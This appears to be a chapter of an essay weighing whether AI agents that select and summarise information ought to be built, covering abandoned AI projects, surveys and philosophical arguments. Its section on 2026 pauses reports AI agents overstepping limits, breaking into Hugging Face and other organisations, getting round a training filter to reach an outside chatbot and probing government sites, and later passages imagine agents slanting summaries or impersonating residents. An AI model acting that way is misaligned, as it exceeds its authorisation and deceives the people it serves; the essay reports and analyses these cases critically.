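Organisations decide against AI systems fairly often, but the public seldom learns why. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for the reasons in academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the factors they found into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from people affected, technical difficulties during development, the organisation's own priorities, shortage of resources, and law. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" is one of ten items under ethics.

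They then looked for actual cases in a public database of AI incidents and controversies and in a survey of people who work on AI systems. In the database, 91 of 2,109 entries, or about 4%, involved an abandoned system. Survey respondents reported 12 abandoned projects, and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but hadn't.

| | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
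|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns played a part | 81 | 3 |
| Technical difficulties played a part | 23 | 14 |
| Shortage of resources played a part | 4 | 9 |

The contrast comes mostly from where Chappidi and Singh looked. The database of controversies includes only systems that caused one, and 77 of the 91 were already in use when their owners gave them up. Outsiders can see when a system causes a scandal, but they can't see the budget decisions behind a cancelled project. The survey reached projects that organisations had dropped without publicity, often because there was no good data or because it was cheaper to buy an existing tool. It had 28 usable responses, too few to show how common each reason is. The paper's text and tables also disagree on some of the database counts, including the one for technical difficulties, which the text gives as 26.

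Autonomy hardly appears among the ethical concerns. Of the database cases with an ethical concern, about half involved discrimination and about half involved privacy or security. In the survey, one respondent named the loss of human agency and autonomy, in a project to identify high-risk labour operations from patterns in data. That project also raised worries about discrimination and privacy, and the team received feedback against building it and couldn't measure what it wanted to predict. With so many other problems, it would be hard to conclude that the concern about autonomy stopped the project.

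The reasons an organisation gives publicly for dropping a system may not be the ones that decided it. When Stanford researchers took their language model Alpaca offline in 2023, critics had complained that it produced misinformation, but the university's spokesperson cited the cost of running it. Chappidi and Singh suggest that appealing to cost could be useful, since an organisation that won't drop a system on ethical grounds may drop it once it sees what lawsuits or proper consultation would cost. This appeal is weak for personal agents, because a company that slants an agent's summaries saves nothing by stopping.

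Abandoned systems also tend to return. The researchers excluded many database entries because the owner had brought the system back, moved it elsewhere or changed one feature. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed using them in Pittsburgh. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to try again when they had more time or staff. Few reported a formal process for deciding whether to start a project, so one that stopped for lack of money could restart the next year without anyone asking whether it was a good idea.

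### Refusals and pauses

A refusal at Wikipedia closely resembles the resident's case. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, planned a short trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles. Volunteer editors objected so strongly that the foundation put the trial on hold, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. Many feared errors and damage to the site's reputation. One complained that the summaries would give the most prominent place in an article to a single unreliable contributor whose words nobody else could edit. This editor was objecting to unaccountable control over what readers see, though more on behalf of other editors than of readers. The foundation remained interested in the technology and said it would involve editors in any such feature.

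The editors could refuse because Wikipedia depends on their unpaid work. Users of a commercial agent have no comparable power over its maker. The companies themselves initiated the best-known pauses of 2026, after their agents had got out of control.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments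 for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the pause to an agent that got round a filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

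Each of these decisions concerned whether the company could keep its agents to their instructions, and none of the reported reasons concerned users' control over their own beliefs and choices. An agent that never left its sandbox or did anything its maker had not authorised could have passed every one of these tests and still left the repair grant out of the Friday summary.

The companies were also answering a narrower question than Weizenbaum's. They stopped particular training runs, tests and a release until they had better safeguards, which assumes that the agents will exist and leaves only their design open. The pauses do disprove the strongest version of the inevitability claim, since two leading companies in fierce competition stopped work they could have continued. But they stopped only for weeks, and in response to break-ins that outsiders could see and investigate. If the people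 who use an agent gradually lost their judgement, there would be no clear moment at which to stop.

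## What are the arguments for and against building them?

Building these agents could be wrong even if the company kept them strictly to their instructions. Opponents argue that people would give up too much control and might never get it back, that they haven't agreed to the change, and that the agents would distort any debate about whether to accept it. Supporters argue that the agents would give people help they would otherwise go without, that adults should be free to choose that help, that what people read now is of poor quality, and that somebody else will probably build the agents anyway.

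### Giving up control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, base their case on how much control people hand over:

1. The more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. A fully autonomous agent leaves them no control.
3. Such agents have no clear benefit that would justify the risks.
4. So nobody should develop them.

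They distinguish five levels. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's steps | Summarises one council report |
| Router | When to carry out each function | Sends a question to the billing or planning page |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Chooses search terms for the council's records |
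| Multi-step agent | Which functions to carry out, when and how | Keeps reading until it has enough for the Friday summary |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Writes and runs its own program to collect residents' views |

They would forbid only the last, which they define as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". It is unclear what counts as a constraint. Many agents now write and run programs inside a sealed environment, and the definition might allow them. But the researchers' table of levels counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous. An earlier version of the argument, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), refers to code options that the developer controls, which suggests a sealed environment alone wouldn't be enough.

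To support the claim about rising risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research. They identified 14 values at stake, such as privacy and truthfulness, and judged how greater autonomy in agents would affect each one. For example, an agent with access to more of a person's accounts could leak their secrets in more ways, and an agent could tailor a false story to people's fears and post it on several platforms. These judgements are plausible, but they don't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

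Events have since given the argument some support. In early 2025, the researchers wrote that companies had held back agents that make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. By late 2026, agents were buying things for ordinary customers, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, where all four researchers worked when they wrote the paper.

The best reply is that the benefits grow as well. Mitchell and colleagues say that agents become more helpful by design at each level, which is hard to reconcile with their finding of no clear benefit at the highest level. They answer that people can have most of the benefits while keeping some control, and they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. But the resident has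 no second source to compare, so asking her to approve each summary would protect her very little.

The five levels also rank agents by how much they control their own program, not by how much they influence people. A model that only summarises the pages it receives is at the lowest level, yet *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of American adults read AI summaries above search results. Banning the top level could prevent break-ins, but the town could still get a slanted Friday summary.

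Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use the same phrase differently, to mean AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They might allow an agent that writes code to carry out a resident's instructions while she supervises it. But they would forbid one that chose its own causes and campaigned for them unsupervised, even if it used only the tools its developer supplied. They also reject any time limit on the ban, because some of their reasons will still apply as the technology improves.

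### Losses that may be permanent

An agent that stays well below full autonomy could still do damage that people can't undo:

1. Heavy use of agents may destroy what people would need to manage without them, such as skills, local newspapers and experienced staff.
2. People couldn't rebuild these things at a cost they would accept.
3. If a mistake may be permanent, and waiting would show whether it is one, people should wait.
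4. So they should wait before deploying such agents.

A hypothetical example shows how much the expected value of using agents depends on whether people can reverse the decision. Suppose that over the next ten years there is an 80% chance that agents would benefit the town by 10 points a year, and a 20% chance that they would harm it by 20 points a year. Other towns are already trying agents, so after one year everyone will know which outcome to expect. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

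| | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The town can't go back | 40 | 72 |
| The town can go back after a year | 76 | 72 |

If the town can't go back, adopting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Waiting gives up one good year but avoids all the bad ones, so it is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. If the town can go back, a bad result loses it only 20 points, so adopting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, slightly more than waiting.

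Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If every town waits, this one will know no more next year than it does now and will have lost a year of whatever benefit agents bring, which reduces the 40 to 36. The argument therefore supports trials in a few places rather than refusal everywhere.

The evidence is also uncertain. Most experiments on lost skills are short, and the claim that people couldn't recover is a forecast, though Boudreaux's reasons for it (unwilling machines, lost skills and the cost of removing the machines) are sensible. A supporter can add that delay does permanent harm too, for instance to a patient whose illness an agent would have caught. The town could also make its choice reversible by keeping a clerk who can still compare proposals. In the example, adopting now and keeping the clerk is better than waiting only if keeping her lowers the score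 by less than 4 points.

### Nobody asked the town

The argument from consent starts from the premise that it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their agreement, as when medical researchers test a drug on a patient without her consent. Its second premise is that agents do this to whole communities, for example when they start writing a town's news without the town's agreement. This affects even people who never use them. A resident who avoids AI still loses her newspaper if her neighbours stop reading it, and if they vote for a new reservoir, she has to live with it. If both premises are true, deploying such agents wrongs her.

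American surveys suggest that many people feel they have little say over AI in their lives. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how much control they had over whether AI is part of their lives. 57% said not much or none, 30% said some, and 13% said a great deal or quite a bit. 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had. AI experts largely want more control too, according to Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life*.

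More recent polls show the same unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% said AI is developing too quickly and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping it under human control a high priority. In another poll, 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to an ABC News account carried by The Pulse of NH in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

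Many people also have little confidence in the institutions that might protect them. Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% have little or no confidence in the American government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lack confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. One in ten didn't know whether they had ever read an AI summary in search results, so it is hard to say they consented to using one.

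But many Americans still accept AI within limits. In the 2025 survey, 73% were willing to let AI help with daily tasks at least a little, though only 13% would accept a lot of help. The Pulse of NH reports that 57% call AI bad for society, while 50% call it good for them personally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. All these surveys are American. Most of their questions concern AI in general, so respondents who want more control may be thinking of their jobs, privacy or phones rather than their sources of information.

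The strongest objection to the argument is that a community can't give every member a veto over what the others read. Nobody individually agreed to newspapers, television or the way their neighbours vote. If 5,000 residents all had to agree, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of doing so, the chance of unanimous agreement would be less than 1%. A community can instead decide together, through elections and laws that people can later change. The argument then requires collective rather than individual consent, but a company that deploys agents before any public decision has neither.

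### A debate the agents would shape

A vote may not settle the matter if the voters learn about agents from agents. The worry is as follows:

1. Public approval justifies a technology only if people form their judgement reasonably independently of it and of those who profit from it.
2. Once agents are common, they will select, summarise and write much of the debate about themselves.
3. The companies that make them have a stake in the result.
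4. So approval that comes after agents are common can't justify having built them.

Even a modest influence could decide a close vote. Suppose 20% of voters rely on agents for their information about a proposed ban, and slanted summaries lead one in twenty of them to switch sides. That is only 1% of all voters, but it moves the margin by two points.

The agents' influence may shape the judgement people use to review it, which is also a problem for Christman's test of autonomy. People who have relied on agents for their reading for ten years might therefore find nothing wrong with the arrangement.

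One objection to this argument is that every medium reports on itself. Newspapers cover press laws and broadcasters cover broadcasting rules, both with obvious interests, yet countries have regulated both. The argument is a reason to discount public approval somewhat, but not to ignore it altogether. It would also apply to public rejection, because if agents run by a rival industry turned people against AI, opponents couldn't rely on the vote either.

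AI's influence still seems far from complete. Labow reports that 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the 2026 elections, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Most Americans read AI summaries but are wary of AI. This is a reason to hold the debate soon. A town could also test whether agents distort what people believe by asking some randomly chosen residents to study the question using agents and others using only documents and meetings, then comparing the two groups' conclusions.

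### Help that people would go without

The case for building starts with people who have nobody to ask. An agent can explain a diagnosis at midnight, translate a letter from a landlord or, in an example from Mitchell and colleagues, help a blind person on a busy staircase. The argument is:

1. Agents give people knowledge and help they would otherwise lack.
2. People with the least access to experts gain the most.
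3. Withholding a large benefit from people who are badly off needs a very good reason.
4. The risks of these agents aren't a good enough reason, so people should build them.

Many people already seek this kind of help from chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of American adults use them for medical advice and 42% to search for information. Among all adults, 28% said chatbots helped keep them informed and 5% said chatbots hurt. Only 49% use chatbots, so about 57% of users felt better informed. But the puzzle experiments showed that feeling informed isn't the same as being informed, and agents may do more good or more harm than chatbots.

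Whether an agent helps also depends on what it replaces. Suppose a person guessing about a symptom is right 40% of the time, an agent 75% and a doctor 90%. Asking the agent raises accuracy by 35 percentage points for someone who has no doctor, but lowers it by 15 for someone who would otherwise have seen one.

Opponents can reply that people with the fewest experts to consult also have the least help in spotting an agent's mistakes. A retired lawyer may recognize bad advice about a lease, but her tenant probably won't. A simpler tool might also provide most of the benefit. A chatbot can answer questions and link to a hospital's advice without monitoring someone's email or posting on a forum. The benefits are therefore a strong argument against banning all AI help, but how strong an argument they are against banning a particular kind of agent depends on what that agent can do that safer tools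 can't.

### Freedom, and what people read already

Adults don't usually need permission to choose their advisers. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for her own good. On this principle, if the resident's choice of how to inform herself mainly affects herself, she may use an agent even if it is bad for her judgement, and banning it would wrongly limit her freedom.

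This argument seems right about an agent that reads to her in private, but it is weaker once her agent posts, votes on her behalf or joins thousands of others in filling garden tanks before a water restriction, since those actions affect other people. Mill also made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, because a person can't appeal to freedom to justify giving up all future freedom. Few uses of an agent come close, but the exception gives governments a reason to ensure that she can always stop using her agent, without deciding for her whether she should. It also matters whom a law restricts, since a rule that a company must not slant its summaries takes away no freedom the user would want.

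Supporters also compare agents with the way people get information now. Machines already rank people's search results and choose the posts in their feeds, often to hold their attention. Supporters say people should build an agent if it would inform them better than these systems do. In their view, critics use the wrong standard when they compare relying on an agent with carefully reading original documents, because few people ever did that.

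It is fair to compare personal agents with social media feeds, and the comparison is a problem for anyone who objects to agents but is content with social media. But an agent that draws on the same feeds may add its own errors to theirs. The feeds' flaws are a reason to improve what people have, which a better search engine or a local reporter might do more cheaply. To win the argument, supporters need to show that agents leave people better informed than feeds do, over months and on questions those people care about.

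### If someone else will build it

Supporters sometimes concede that an agent would do harm but still defend building it. They argue that if one company refuses, another will build the same thing, perhaps with less care, so refusing would not prevent the harm. On their view, a person should do whatever leads to the least harm, so the careful company should build it.

Bernard Williams described a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work, and his wife's job strains their young family. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says the research will continue without George, and that the man likely to take the job instead would pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should clearly accept.

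Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He argued that a person's deepest commitments are part of who he is, so it is absurd to demand that George abandon his whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do. In his view, George has a special responsibility for what he does himself, beyond his share in preventing harm by others. An engineer who believes that hidden persuasion is wrong could therefore refuse to build it even if someone else would soon take her place.

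Integrity has limits as a guide. George's refusal would leave his family poor and protect nobody from the weapons. Williams himself accepted that consequences matter. In his companion case, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams allowed that this might be right, though not obviously so. It is also unclear whether a company with thousands of staff and shareholders has integrity in the sense George does.

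Even someone who cares only about results needs to check the claim that a rival will build the agent if the company doesn't. Let H be the harm from the company's own agent, R the harm from a rival's version, and q the chance that the rival builds it only if the company refuses. Refusing then reduces expected harm by H − qR. If H and R are both 100 and q is 90%, refusing still prevents 10 units of harm. If R is 120 instead, refusing adds 8 units, and the two choices are equally harmful when q is about 83%. A small change in the company's guess about its rival can therefore reverse the answer. That guess can't be verified, and the company making it usually wants to build the agent.

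Competition adds to the pressure to sell agents that flatter their users. Suppose two companies would each earn £3 million if neither sold a flattering agent, and £2 million if both did. A company that sold one alone would earn £4 million and leave its rival with nothing. Each company earns more by selling the agent whatever the other does, so both sell it and each earns £1 million less than if neither had. Telling either company to be more responsible won't help much, but a law that binds both will. If selling alone earned only £2.5 million, perhaps because customers disliked being flattered, each company would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

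States have no government above them to pass such a law. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage. A science teacher in the same article rejects the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Her objection is partly moral but also practical, because the strength of the competition argument depends on what is being built. A government that stopped developing AI for cyber defence might well become vulnerable, but it is much less clear what it would lose by keeping undisclosed agents out of its own elections, even if other countries allowed them in theirs.

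### Refusing or reducing the harm

People who accept that a harmful system will exist must still choose whether to make it less harmful or refuse any part in it. Ethan Zuckerman discusses this choice in Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), beginning with prisons. In 2020, after a campaign that the architect Raphael Sperry began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects forbade its members to design execution chambers or cells for prolonged solitary confinement. The harm-reduction objection to the ban was that if humane architects refused, less humane ones would design the cells.

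Sperry and his colleagues answered that the quality of a prison's design is secondary when the people inside shouldn't be there. Zuckerman agrees that improving an unjust system can help perpetuate it. But he doesn't say whether the ban led to fewer people in solitary confinement, so the case shows that a profession can refuse collectively, but not how much its refusal achieves.

In his other main example, refusal led to a different project. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, was working with a team to improve algorithms that recommend whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that even a better algorithm would help sustain an unjust system of detention. The team instead built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

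A comparable project in the town would stop profiling residents to find out which arguments persuade them. It might instead check the council's reports for missing costs, or track which residents' letters the councillors answer.

Police use of facial recognition makes the choice harder. These systems misidentify women and people of colour more often than white men, and police in Michigan held an innocent Black man for 30 hours after a false match. Engineers could reduce such errors, but by 2023 more than 20 American cities and states had banned or restricted the technology. Some later reversed those decisions. Zuckerman thinks refusing the technology may be better than improving it where surveillance falls mainly on poor and marginalised people, because even an accurate system could be unjust.

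The prison and policing cases suggest a way to choose between refusal and harm reduction. Refusal makes most sense when an agent's purpose is wrong, because improving the agent then makes it more harmful. An agent that poses as forty residents, for example, does more harm if it is more convincing. Harm reduction makes most sense when the purpose is good but the execution is poor, as with a personal agent that makes mistakes about the water supply. The choice is harder when good and bad purposes are mixed, as with an agent that gives useful summaries but earns its maker money by keeping people from the originals. An engineer at that company might improve the links, but her work could also make the product look more trustworthy than it is.

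### Which agents each argument covers

Most of these arguments apply to some agents much better than to others, and each needs at least one factual claim to be true.

| Argument | Agents it covers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ceded control | Mainly those that write and run their own code | Risks outgrow benefits as people give up control |
| Permanent loss | Those that replace skills, staff or institutions | People couldn't restore what they lost |
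| Consent | Any that affect people who don't use them | The effects on those people are serious |
| Self-shaped debate | Widely used ones that report or argue about AI | They shift opinion enough to matter |
| Help | Those that assist people who lack experts | They beat people's other options, including simpler tools |
| Freedom | Personal agents in private use | Using them has little effect on others |
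| Poor baseline | Those that replace feeds and searches | They inform people better than feeds do |
| Replacement | All, when the choice is whether to build | Someone else would do at least as much harm |

The replacement argument applies to the widest range of agents, but it covers fewer kinds of decisions than the other arguments because it doesn't apply to what a council permits on its own forum. The arguments about consent and self-shaped debate depend on how many people use an agent, since one resident's agent barely affects her neighbours, while the same product in every household could affect all of them. The domination argument isn't in the table because it depends on who controls an agent.

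None of the arguments against building is a good reason to forbid every agent that handles knowledge. Almost none of those arguments apply to a tool that, when asked, finds a document for one person who could find it herself.

### Forbidding only some

Mitchell and colleagues propose a middle position, which is to forbid fully autonomous agents and allow the rest. This rule addresses agents that escape their limits, which could cause sudden and severe harm. It would need to define those limits clearly, since many programmers now rely on agents that write and run code. It would do little about influence on beliefs, because even a simple summariser can shape what people believe.

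A ban on undisclosed agents in public debate fits the town's forum better. It would not restrict private use, and campaigners could still use agents identified as AI. It would also let people know whether they are arguing with an AI agent. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of Americans think it very or extremely important to be able to tell whether AI made a picture, video or text, while 53% have little or no confidence that they can.

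The main weakness of a ban is enforcement, because the people it most needs to stop will hide what they are doing. Suppose a company creates 1,000 false residents and moderators catch 90% of them. On a forum with 200 real regulars, the remaining 100 would make up a third of the participants. Stronger identity checks would catch more but would also make it harder to criticise the council anonymously. A ban would still make the deception riskier and more expensive, and it would give moderators a clear reason to remove an account without judging its opinions. The ban also needs a rule for a resident who drafts a post with AI, reads it and posts it under her own name. She is answerable for what it says, so her case looks closer to using a ghostwriter than to using an impostor.

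A ban is more tempting for elections because the result binds everyone and comes from a single day's choices. But a broad ban would remove practical help with voting along with advice on whom to choose. Labow reports that 12% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, and 10% to find out how to register. The people who lost this help might be those who find official websites hardest to use. A narrower rule could forbid agents from impersonating voters or recommending candidates, while letting them explain where to vote and what each candidate has promised.

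Even that rule would be hard to apply to summaries, because an agent can favour a candidate without recommending her, by choosing which promises to mention. A ban that applied only in the month before the vote would also miss the Friday summaries from the previous eleven months. To cover those, the town would need to check what the agent selects throughout the year, and someone would have to decide what a fair account of the reservoir dispute includes.
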